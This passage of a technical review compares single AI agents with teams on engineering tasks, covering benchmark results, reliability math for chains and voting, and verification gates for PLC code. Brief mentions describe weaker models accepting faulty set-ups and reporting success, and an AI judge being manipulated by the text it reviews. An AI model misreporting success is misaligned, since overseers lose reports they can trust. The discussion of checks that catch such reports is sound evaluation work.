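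Teams did help those newer models. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. These results, from only one benchmark, fit the idea that weaker single agents have more to gain from teams. Models have improved a lot since then. If the saturation effect is real, each improvement leaves fewer tasks on which a team is worth using, unless companies give their agents harder tasks, which they probably will.

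A company that can afford a strong model for only some of its agents may do better giving it to the workers than to the orchestrator. Centralized teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same developer scored two to five percentage points higher when the workers had the strong one. The direction was the same for all three developers, but the gaps are small for a benchmark of 100 tasks.

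### Comparisons at equal cost

Three agents that each try a problem have three chances to get it right, so measuring the benefit of their teamwork requires comparing them with a single agent that also gets several chances.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworks a 2025 experiment on debate between AI agents. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that answered, read one another's answers and answered again were right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote over the same five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the agents would have done better without the discussion.

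Debate is also more expensive than it looks, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. For K agents and T rounds, the cost in single attempts is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, one debate costs as much as 20 separate attempts.

The same audit covers nine studies, including work by Kim, Gu and colleagues. Eight of them compared teams with a single agent that could make several attempts or had a matched budget. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than that agent, and they were less accurate on average in each of the eight studies. Teams did better in the ninth study, which the audit puts in a separate category. Of 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt, the team lost its advantage in 53 when the single agent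 could make several attempts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, with the same limit on reasoning tokens for each system. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debating pair 38.0% and a sequential chain of agents 37.6%. At every limit except the smallest, which was too low for any system to reason usefully, the single agent was the best or statistically level with the best. The result is less certain for the two Gemini models because their visible reasoning often stopped well short of the limit, so the systems may not have used equal numbers of tokens.

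They also offer a theoretical reason. If an agent writes a message using only its context, the message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the whole context will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the message. The summary that left out the meaning of "gripper closed" lost information in this way.

Language models, however, overlook facts in the middle of long documents and lose track of relevant facts among many others. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams of agents to catch up with a single agent when the context is long or noisy, since an agent given a short, clean extract may find what the single agent missed.

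The argument also assumes that the single agent already has all the evidence. More generally, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states that messages can add information only if the agents hold different evidence and their combined evidence bears on the answer. Agents that all read the same prompt can't inform one another, although the extra computation may still help. Even with different evidence, the agents have to pass on the right parts and interpret them correctly. In an experiment that split the clues to a multiple-choice question between agents, an open-weight model failed to do this and scored below chance.

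This partly reconciles the audit with the gains on financial analysis. Most debate experiments give every agent the same question and no way to look anything up. The financial workers searched different sources, so each could return information that the orchestrator didn't have. It is unclear how much of their gain would remain in a comparison with a single agent given the same number of steps.

Engineering tasks can rarely use a majority vote as a baseline, because two correct PLC programs can look quite different. The equivalent is to have one agent write several programs and use a test to pick one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a similar comparison for any open-ended output, in which one final model call takes all the independent attempts as input.

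### A stent and a theorem

Two projects from 2026 both succeeded, one with a single agent and the other with a team. Neither tried the alternative, so they can't prove that their arrangement was the best one. But they show which features of a task can suit a single agent or a team.

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, had a single agent redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a doctor expands with a balloon inside a narrowed artery. Expansion strains the bends in the mesh, and the agent had to reduce that strain without making the expanded stent narrower or shorter, or using more metal. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, could set about 1,650 values in the CAD model, from overall proportions to small bumps on a single bend. It could run up to 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

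In each round, the agent submitted up to three designs, with its reasons and predictions. Ordinary software built, meshed and simulated them, then returned the strain at every bend, labelled with the names from the agent's design files. The agent could also analyse the full results with its own code. It first gave whole families of bends the same shape and corrected individual bends only at the end. The final design had 32% less strain by the chosen measure, and the model calls cost US$19.

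Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes parts automatically, improved the same stent by a tenth with the same 15 simulations and then could not improve it further. This is a rare comparison between an agent and a single-task tool, though it includes neither an engineer nor a team of agents. The agent's advantage was smaller on an easier problem with only four values to set, where a good conventional optimiser was competitive.

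Two checks make the result more convincing. When Starostina and colleagues secretly shuffled the strain figures among the bends, the agent aimed its changes at the wrong places, so it had been using those figures and not just its general knowledge of stents. They also tested an earlier design by the agent in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never used, and the stent was still 14% less strained than the original. However, people had to prepare the adjustable CAD model and the simulation, because weaker AI models accept a faulty set-up and report success.

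The stent design had few parts that separate agents could work on independently. All the bends share one limit on metal and one on width, so an agent that thickened its own bends would use up metal that another needed. Each simulation also evaluates the whole stent, and the best next design depends on everything learned so far. Simulations were scarce, and extra agents would not have provided more of them.

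The other project was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a formal language whose software checks each deduction. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher's mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do next.

A team of agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which of those were ready to prove. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents seldom interfered with one another's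 work.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which a lead agent and 999 helpers produced a proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. They shared their work through a general-purpose database and used a third as many output tokens as the original team. The speed-up is partly due to a head start, since the agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first run. They also had a newer model, so the number of agents doesn't explain the whole difference.

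Formal proofs are unusually well suited to teams of agents. A statement in Lean has an exact meaning, so an agent can prove it without knowing why another agent needs it. Lean then checks the proof, so the agents don't have to discuss whether it is right. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues more generally that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers.

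The failed attempts suggest that even a divisible task needs a good way to keep track of it. A vendor's test also suggests that coordination matters. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor had an older and a newer team of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch, and that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The test compared two teams, so it doesn't show how a single agent would have done.

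### Which parts of the gripper job can be split

The gripper cell involves both kinds of work. The control program and the simulation can proceed in parallel, as in the earlier task graph, but only after someone has settled the closing time and the meaning of "gripper closed". These serve the same purpose as the statements in Lean, except that no compiler checks whether two agents understand them the same way.

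Testing is also easy to divide. Each test has its own closing time and starting state, and none depends on another's result, so a hundred could run at once. Ordinary software can run a list of tests, so this may not require a hundred agents. Agents would be more useful for reading the manuals of the gripper, the lift and the sensors. Each agent could extract the facts about one device, much as in the financial analysis.

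The logic that links the gripper to the lift is more like the stent. Whether the lift may rise depends on what the gripper has done, and a change to one affects the other. If one agent wrote the gripper's code and another the lift's, they would have to agree on the very signal that caused the trouble. Repairing the program after a failed test is also sequential, because the agent has to see the failure, work out the cause, change the code and test again. It helps if the agent remembers what it has already tried.

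Suppose reading the requirements takes an agent 10 minutes, writing the program and building the simulation take 30 minutes each, and testing and repair take 40. One agent needs 110 minutes. Two agents need 80 if one writes the program while the other builds the simulation and they spend no time on messages, but half an hour of misunderstandings would cancel the gain. A factory with forty such cells is a better case for a team, because most of the work on one cell doesn't depend on the others. The exceptions are the points where parts pass from one cell to the next, which need an agreed signal before the agents start.

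A company could measure how often one agent succeeds alone, and how much a second attempt would help, before it builds a team of agents. If an agent writes a working program 70% of the time, two independent attempts will include at least one working program 91% of the time. Two attempts cost at most twice as much as one and need no coordination, but they require a test that can distinguish a working program from a faulty one. A test that doesn't include a slow gripper would accept the half-second timer on either attempt.

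## How reliability changes with more stages and more agents

Each stage of an engineering workflow builds on earlier results, so a small error rate per stage can become a large one for the whole job. Extra agents can raise that error rate by adding places where something can go wrong, or lower it by catching or outvoting mistakes. Simple probability gives a baseline for both effects, and several experiments from 2026 show how far real agents depart from it. These experiments compare single agents and groups of agents with one another, not with engineers who pass work between single-task tools.

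### The reliability of a chain

Suppose a job has m stages, and each gives a correct result with probability r when its input is correct. If the stages fail independently and nobody corrects any errors, the chance that the final result is right is

R = rᵐ

If each stage is 95% reliable, a ten-stage job succeeds 59.9% of the time and a twenty-stage job 35.8% of the time. Raising the reliability of each stage to 99% helps, but a 100-stage job still succeeds only 36.6% of the time. The same calculation applies to any sequence of dependent steps, whether a single agent, a team of agents or a series of single-task tools performs them, though with single-task tools an engineer may notice a mistake along the way.

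Now add a check after every stage. It catches 80% of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends whatever it catches back for one retry. Out of 1,000 results, 950 are right the first time and 50 are wrong. The check catches 40 of the wrong ones, and the retry puts 38 of those right. In general, if a stage has an error rate of p = 1 − r and the check catches a fraction d of its errors, the result is right with probability

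r + pdr = r(1 + pd)

which here is 98.8%. Ten such stages succeed about 88.6% of the time, and twenty 78.5%. Of the 12 results in 1,000 that are still wrong, about ten go to the next stage unnoticed. The check flags the other two, because the retry was wrong as well, and an engineer can deal with those.

### Where the assumptions fail

The stages of a real job rarely fail independently, because they use the same documents and often the same language model, and some jobs are harder than others. If each of ten stages fails on 5% of jobs, the chain succeeds 95% of the time when they all fail on the same jobs, but only 50% of the time when no two fail on the same job. A company that measures each stage separately knows only that the chain's success rate is somewhere between those two figures.

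Later stages can also correct errors, so an estimate that ignores repairs is too pessimistic. In the gripper cell, the agent that writes the tests might notice that the program never reads the gripper's sensor, and fix the program. Suppose each stage spoils 5% of the correct work it receives but repairs 20% of the errors. As the chain gets longer, the share of correct results approaches 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. It is 81% after ten stages and 80% after twenty, compared with 59.9% and 35.8% without repairs.

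The assumed check, however, is better than most real ones. If it also rejected one correct result in ten, including on retries, each stage would deliver a correct and accepted result 97.0% of the time, and ten stages would do so 74% of the time. In nearly all the additional failures, the workflow would stop, in many cases because the check had rejected correct work. The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. An agent that wrote a half-second timer because the requirements were ambiguous will probably write it again, unless the check returns a description of the error.

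### Planting an error and following it

We can't work out from probability alone how often agents pass on a mistake. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this by running teams of agents on the same questions twice, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested six kinds of team, including a chain, a debate and a group that voted, using three language models from the Qwen family.

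The loss of accuracy depended mainly on how many agents saw the error. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent saw it. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also depended on the kind of team. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a densely connected team, but only from 34% to 28% in one that worked in rounds of feedback.

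An agent with the correct facts can contradict an agent that has them wrong, but if the copy they all share is wrong, no agent has anything to check it against. In the gripper cell, a wrong closing time in the requirements document is therefore probably more dangerous than one agent's misreading of a correct document.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from measurements of each agent on its own. They scored how much the planted error changed an agent's input and how much that changed its output. In a simplified version with one number per agent, an agent with a gain of 0.8 passes on 80% of the change it receives. The gains multiply along a chain, so three such agents pass on 51% of the original change, while three with a gain of 1.2 enlarge it to 173%. If an error can reach the final agent by several routes, the contributions are added together. The full method replaces each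 number with a matrix because one type of error can turn into another. For example, an irrelevant passage might lead to a false statement.

The method ranked the experimental conditions well by how strongly their final outputs would change. Its average rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a formula that went directly from the planted error to the final output. It was hardly better than that formula at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned the scores, which measure how much the content changed, not the probability that the task fails.

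### Errors that fade, and facts that fade with them

Errors can also shrink as later agents rewrite earlier answers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to black holes. Each agent saw the question and every earlier answer, then wrote a new answer. The results track mistakes the agents made by themselves. The researchers also planned runs with planted errors and with five or seven agents, but report no results for them.

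The researchers split each answer into separate claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score combines the claims' similarity to reference facts with another language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, kept 21% as errors, made 7% worse and deleted 11%.

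Accuracy fell as well, from 0.789 to 0.769. The agents apparently removed some errors by saying less, and lost correct details in the process. In engineering, a missing fact, such as the gripper's closing time, can be as harmful as a false one. A single agent that could look up documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain's.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. For example, Llama's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places. A separate comparison of all six orders gave final hallucination scores from 0.263 to 0.338, with the lowest when Llama went last. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still finished 0.08 to 0.09 below GPT-5.3's average as the first agent. Later agents therefore seem to reduce hallucination, but the reduction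 is closer to 0.09 than to the 0.15 in the main result.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

A third approach leaves the agents alone and looks for signs of trouble in their traces. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a statistical model to estimate whether an agent's answer is wrong from its own uncertainty and its exchange with the agent before it. With one sender, the formula is

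log-odds of an error = b + (1 − s)δ₀ + sδ₁

Here b reflects the receiving agent's own uncertainty, and s is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. δ₀ and δ₁ are adjustments based on the text of the exchange, δ₀ for a correct sender and δ₁ for a wrong one. δ₁ can be negative, for instance when the receiver appears to have spotted the sender's mistake, whereas some earlier methods assume that an upstream error can only raise the risk downstream.

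As a made-up example, suppose b is −2, which alone means a 12% risk of error, δ₀ is −0.5 and δ₁ is 2. If the sender has a 20% chance of being wrong, the adjustments cancel and the risk stays at 12%. If the sender has a 60% chance of being wrong, the log-odds rise to −1 and the risk rises to 27%. The resulting risk is then used as s for the next agent in the chain.

Ganguly and colleagues tested whether the exchange between agents helps a model predict which answers are wrong, using four-agent teams of small Qwen models that answered mathematical, medical and general questions. They measured AUROC, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer a higher risk than a right one, where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Using the exchange between agents raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over using the receiver's text alone. In chains, AUROC rose from 0.631 using only the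 previous agent's own uncertainty to 0.655 when the risk estimate was carried forward through every stage. These gains are modest, and 0.655 is too low for the model to approve results on its own.

On the medical questions, some receivers also went wrong when the sender was right, and the model could distinguish them from the others with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.88. Agents can therefore introduce errors as well as pass them on, but these adjustments can't show how often they do either. In two of the three team layouts, deliberately swapping the labels for right and wrong senders improved the predictions. Adding a training step that used the true labels fixed this but barely changed the overall accuracy.

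### What 17-fold error amplification means

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 configurations and report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot mean 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53% of the tasks, and even doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

| Layout | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed, averaged over all benchmarks | Failures relative to one agent |
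|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |

The large numbers are trace-level estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the recorded runs. The simpler task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. The paper reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3, but its average success rates give the slightly lower figures in the last column. By this measure, independent agents failed about a sixth more often than centralized teams, whereas the trace-level figures show a fourfold difference.

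The trace-level figure for independent agents is also hard to interpret. These agents exchange no messages, and the paper records no coordination failures for them, but they have the highest amplification. The paper attributes this to their mistakes reaching the final answer unchecked. That is plausible, but it describes a missing check rather than errors spreading between agents.

The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success in the study's regression (p = 0.658), though it did in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022). The analysis uses one amplification value per layout for all six benchmarks, so it can't fully separate the effect of amplification from other differences between layouts.

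The same study has better evidence that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. Agents left out facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. The rate of contradictions was also lower in centralized teams, at 9.1% compared with 16.8%. An engineer choosing a layout should use these rates and the task-level ratio, and ignore the factor of 17.

### Three agents and a vote

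A company can also have extra agents repeat a stage, so that one agent's mistake no longer decides the result. In the standard arrangement, three agents do the same task separately, and a voter accepts any answer that at least two of them give.

Let each agent fail with probability p. All three fail with probability p³, and exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p). If any two failures are enough to defeat the vote, its failure rate is

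3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 10% this is 2.8%, so tripling the agents removes almost three quarters of the failures.

This assumes that the agents fail independently, which is unlikely if they read the same misleading document. Suppose half of each agent's failures have a shared cause. The cause strikes 5% of the time and defeats all three agents at once. In the remaining 95% of cases, each agent must fail with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, to bring its total back to 10%. The voting formula turns 5.26% into 0.80%, and the overall failure rate becomes

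0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 5.8%

The voter can fail too. A language model acting as the voter may pick the wrong answer, and a program may treat two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement. If the voter fails 1% of the time, the overall failure rate becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.058, or about 6.7%. That is still better than 10%, but the improvement is only about half of what the simple formula gives. Adding more agents can't bring the rate below 6%, because voter failures and the shared cause would remain.

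Voting also works less well when the agents differ in quality, since two weak agents can outvote a strong one. If the best agent fails with probability p₁ and the others with p₂ and p₃, an independent vote beats the best agent only when

p₂p₃(1 − 2p₁) < p₁(1 − p₂ − p₃)

With failure rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, the vote fails 3.7% of the time, almost twice as often as the best agent alone.

### A test with nine chemicals

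Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested voting among three models on a real task. Their software finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) website, captures it as images and has a vision model list the official hazard statements. They tested only the last step, using saved copies of the pages, and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the right statements. The experiment compares the vote with each model alone on this one bounded task, and does not measure reliability in a longer workflow.

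Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. Server errors ruined three of the 270 calls. Two substances had a single hazard statement and the other seven had several. The vote kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. The table gives the number of failures, the estimated probability of failure on demand, and the estimated chance of getting ten requests right in a row. Both estimates assume that 80% of future requests concern substances with several statements.

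| | One statement | Several statements | Failure on demand | Ten right in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 0.9% to 1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% | 60% to 89% |

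The vote protected well against the weaker models, masking 36 of the 37 individual failures. Picking one of the three models at random would have given a wrong answer on 18% of the harder runs, compared with 1.4% for the vote. But the vote did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. If the models failed independently and the other two kept their observed failure rates, the vote would beat the best model only if that model failed on more than about 7.8% of the harder runs.

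The calculated vote looks worse than the observed one because Gemini and Qwen failed on different substances. If their failures had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about three of the 70 runs (0.101 × 0.429 × 70), but they were never wrong together. All of Gemini's failures were on one of the seven substances, and Qwen's were on three others. This is weak evidence that the models have different weaknesses, since there is a 4/7 chance of no overlap by luck.

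The vote failed once, on acetone, because of its backup rule. A server error had removed Gemini's reply, so the rule kept a statement only if both remaining models reported it, and one of them left a statement out. This rule can lose more statements than using one model. If each model independently misses a statement 10% of the time, the pair loses it 19% of the time.

The estimates in the table assume that the voter fails once in a thousand requests. Tunctürk and colleagues also calculated that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote's failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, which would erase most of its advantage over Gemini alone. Shared causes of failure among the models had much less effect, raising the top of the range only from 6.2% to 7.2% in the most extreme case. The effect is small partly because the method defines shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failures, and GPT-5-mini,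 the best model, had none. Three copies of one fallible model would be much more vulnerable to shared causes.

Nine substances are too few to show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is more reliable. The ranges in the table reflect different starting assumptions in the statistical model and leave out sampling uncertainty. They were also calculated as if ten readings of the same page were ten separate tests, although a model that misreads a page once will often misread it again. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, GPT-5-mini's range widened to between 0.4% and 33.5%, and the calculated range for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, so the two largely overlap.

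### The case for more agents

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company Lyzr, makes a much stronger claim for redundancy. Its title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The paper describes a system that breaks a job into small tasks and has five agents do each one. Software groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group. If that group contains less than 60% of the answers, the system adds more agents, up to 13.

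For an odd number of agents n, the chance that most of them are wrong is

Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a vote of thirteen is wrong about one time in a million. Patel and colleagues report that their system met the standard of 3.4 errors per million on financial documents, customer support and contracts. They also report that it cost 80% less than a single expensive model, with 47% more delay. The saving is credible in principle, since five cheap models can cost less than one expensive model.

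The reliability figure is much harder to believe. The formula assumes that the agents make independent errors, but the paper also reports that errors have a correlation of 0.08 even between models from different companies. It gives a formula for this case, in which a fraction ρ of the cases behave as if there were only one agent:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (rate for independent agents) + ρp

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. The paper nevertheless gives 0.99 as the highest correlation the system can tolerate. That appears to be an algebraic mistake, since solving the formula for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

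The frequency of contested votes also suggests that the assumptions are wrong. Patel and colleagues report that about 11% of tasks had a contested vote, such as three against two. If five agents each made independent errors 5% of the time, two or more would be wrong on only 2.3% of tasks. Either the agents made more errors than the formula assumes, they tended to make errors on the same tasks, or the software treated some correct answers as different.

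Voting is still worthwhile if the target is more modest. By the formula for correlated errors, five agents from different model families would be wrong 0.5% of the time, a tenth of one agent's error rate. Going from five agents to 13 would reduce this only to 0.4%, because the shared errors remain. Making the agents more varied helps more than adding agents. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between copies of the same model, which fell to 0.18 when they made the model's answers more random. With five agents, those correlations imply error rates of 2.2% and 1.0%.

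Voting requires tasks with one correct answer that software can compare, and Patel and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a small task. Five agents could vote on the gripper's maximum closing time or the address of its sensor signal, but not on a whole PLC program. Splitting a job into smaller tasks makes voting easier but adds stages, so voting has to prevent more errors than the extra stages introduce.

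### Voting compared with checking

The table compares voting and checking as two ways of using extra effort on the same ten-stage job. Without protection, each stage is wrong 5% of the time, and all ten are protected in the same way. The "half shared" column shows the case where half of a stage's failures have a cause, such as an ambiguous requirement, that would make every attempt at that stage fail. Failures at different stages are still assumed to be independent.

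| Protection at each stage | Job succeeds, independent attempts | Job succeeds, half shared | Attempts for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 59.9% | 10 |
| Check that catches 80% of errors, one retry | 88.6% | 73% | About 10.4, plus the checks |
| Vote of three with a perfect voter | 93.0% | 76% | 30 |

Voting is slightly more reliable than checking in both columns but needs almost three times as many attempts. Its advantage depends on how reliable the voters are. If each of the ten voters failed 1% of the time, the 93.0% would fall to 84%, below the result for checking. A check also flags some of the errors it cannot fix, but when three agents share a misunderstanding, they will agree and the error will go unflagged.

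A three-way vote at only the last stage would raise the unprotected chain's success rate from 59.9% to just 62.6%, because most failures would already have happened. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the final agent can't remove an error that they all receive from an earlier stage.

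## Checking results between stages

The 80% catch rate in the ten-stage calculation was an assumption. A real verification gate's catch rate depends on what it compares the result with. The table lists six kinds of check for PLC programs, ordered roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence about the working machine. It applies each to the faulty program that waits half a second and then raises the lift.

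| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for the half-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's opinion | A model found nothing wrong | Fails only if the model thinks of a slow gripper |
| Compiler | The code follows the rules of the language | Passes |
| Formal proof | The program has the stated properties for every input considered | Fails only if somebody stated that the lift must wait for a grip signal |
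| Running program | The outputs were right for the inputs tried | Passes if the test looks only at the order of commands |
| Simulated plant | The simulated workpiece ended up in the right place | Fails if the tests include a slow gripper |
| Real plant | The machine did the job during the trial | Passes while the gripper is new |

The order is only rough. A proof covers every input but usually leaves out the machinery. A simulation includes it, but only under the conditions somebody tries.

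### Where each check falls short

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a method for checking AI-written work against the original request. It notes that a model acting as a judge can be manipulated by the text it reviews and favours its own writing. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industrial report, warns that checking code against vague or contradictory requirements can create false confidence, so its tool lists defects in the requirements separately from the rules it can enforce.

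Compilers can reject correct programs and accept faulty ones. In PLCWorld, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, one compiler rejected 31 of the 100 correct reference programs because of how they converted or mixed number types. Another compiler accepted 94 programs from AutoPLC, a workflow that uses compiler messages to repair code. Those programs still failed the task or broke a safety rule in 40% of their test cases.

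A formal verifier explores every behaviour of a mathematical model of the program. It either proves a stated property or finds a counterexample, unless it runs out of time or can't handle the code. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a team with separate agents for coding, compiling, formal verification and debugging. When Kim and colleagues tested a version of this team with a two-minute limit per verification attempt, verification ran out of time on 69 of 100 programs. In a test reported in *SemaPLC*, a verifier could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties of 32 programs that contained a standard delay timer. The half-second wait in the lift program is this kind of timer.

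A proof can also succeed only because the property's triggering condition never arises. For example, the property "whenever the program reports a gripper fault, it stops the lift" is true of any program that never reports gripper faults. Shashank's method checks for this by trying to prove that the condition can never arise.

Running the program shows its outputs, but the tester has to know which outputs are right. With a simulated plant, the tester can instead specify where the workpiece should end up. The result then depends on the simulation's accuracy, and Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated devices with measurements from physical equipment. Few studies include tests on real machinery. *LLM4PLC* (2024), an early exception, used external checking tools to correct generated code and tested the system on a small model factory. The checks raised the rate of successful generation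 from 47% to 72%.

### How SemaPLC's gate works

SemaPLC, published in August 2026, puts one agent inside an ordinary program that decides when the work is finished. It works as follows:

1. The system looks up the project's existing signal names, function blocks and build rules.
2. The agent writes the requested section and leaves the rest of the project alone.
3. The new code goes through three checks. The agent reviews it against the requirement using a checklist that developers wrote, a compiler builds the whole project, and the agent runs a test copy with chosen inputs to see whether the outputs are right.
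4. If a check fails, the agent uses the error report to repair the code. Each check can prompt at most two repairs.
5. Any edit cancels every earlier pass, so all the checks run again. The repair counts carry over.
6. The system accepts the program once the current version has passed every check. If the repairs or the budget run out first, it reports the task as incomplete and lists what remains unresolved.

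Step 5 is strict because even a small edit can affect several checks, and the system does not rely on the agent to predict which ones. The gate also compares each reported pass with the log of tool calls. If the log doesn't support a pass, the gate treats the check as not done.

In one task from a coking refinery, a runtime check caught an error that the compiler had missed. The requirement specified a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority if both happened. The agent's draft compiled but used one fixed setting for both situations. When the runtime check simulated low flow, it got 2500 instead of 500. The agent corrected the choice of setting, and the new version went through the checks again.

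The gate ensures that the delivered version is the one that passed the checks. It can't ensure that the checks were the right ones, because the same agent writes the code, reviews it, and devises the runtime tests. If the agent misunderstands the requirement, it can make the same mistake in the code and the checks. The paper acknowledges this and scores the finished programs with separate tests that the agent never sees.

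### What the gate achieved

SemaPLC's first benchmark has 117 small, self-contained programs. A program passes if a formal verifier proves at least 80% of its required properties, so a passing program may still violate some of them. Averaged over seven language models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of the tasks, and Agents4PLC, the best of three earlier workflows, passed 63.9%. The tasks came from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and PLC engineers had to correct or clarify 53 of them first. In many cases the fault was in the properties used for scoring.

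The second benchmark has 65 tasks, each of which adds a section to an existing plant project. Its runtime score, from 0 to 100, measures how often the program's outputs match those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, compared with 31.4 for AutoPLC, the next best. To find out which checks mattered, the researchers added them one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Checks in use | Projects that compile | Runtime score | Tokens per task |
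|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Review against the requirement | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and running program | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

The compiler helps partly by getting more programs to run, since a program that doesn't build scores zero. The runtime check added another 10.4 points while the share of projects that compiled hardly changed. With all three checks, 24.4% of the outputs tested still had wrong values, and 21.5% were missing or came from programs that didn't run.

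SemaPLC uses one agent and Agents4PLC uses several, so having more agents cannot explain SemaPLC's lead. The gate may not explain all of it either, because SemaPLC also gives its agent reference material on PLC programming, access to tools and a larger budget. On the plant projects, it made about five times as many model requests as Agents4PLC and cost 1.5 times as much. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate the gate's effect at equal cost. The table above is the best evidence for the gate, but even there each added check also increases computation. None of these comparisons includes an engineer using a compiler and a simulator, and the reported 45% time saving at KUKA comes from internal projects, not these tests.

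### PLCWorld's simulated plants

PLCWorld, from October 2026, runs each program under several conditions and counts each run as one case. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space. GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times, with no checks or revisions, and succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones. In the hard tasks that involved positioning equipment, 65% of the cases that ran broke a safety rule.

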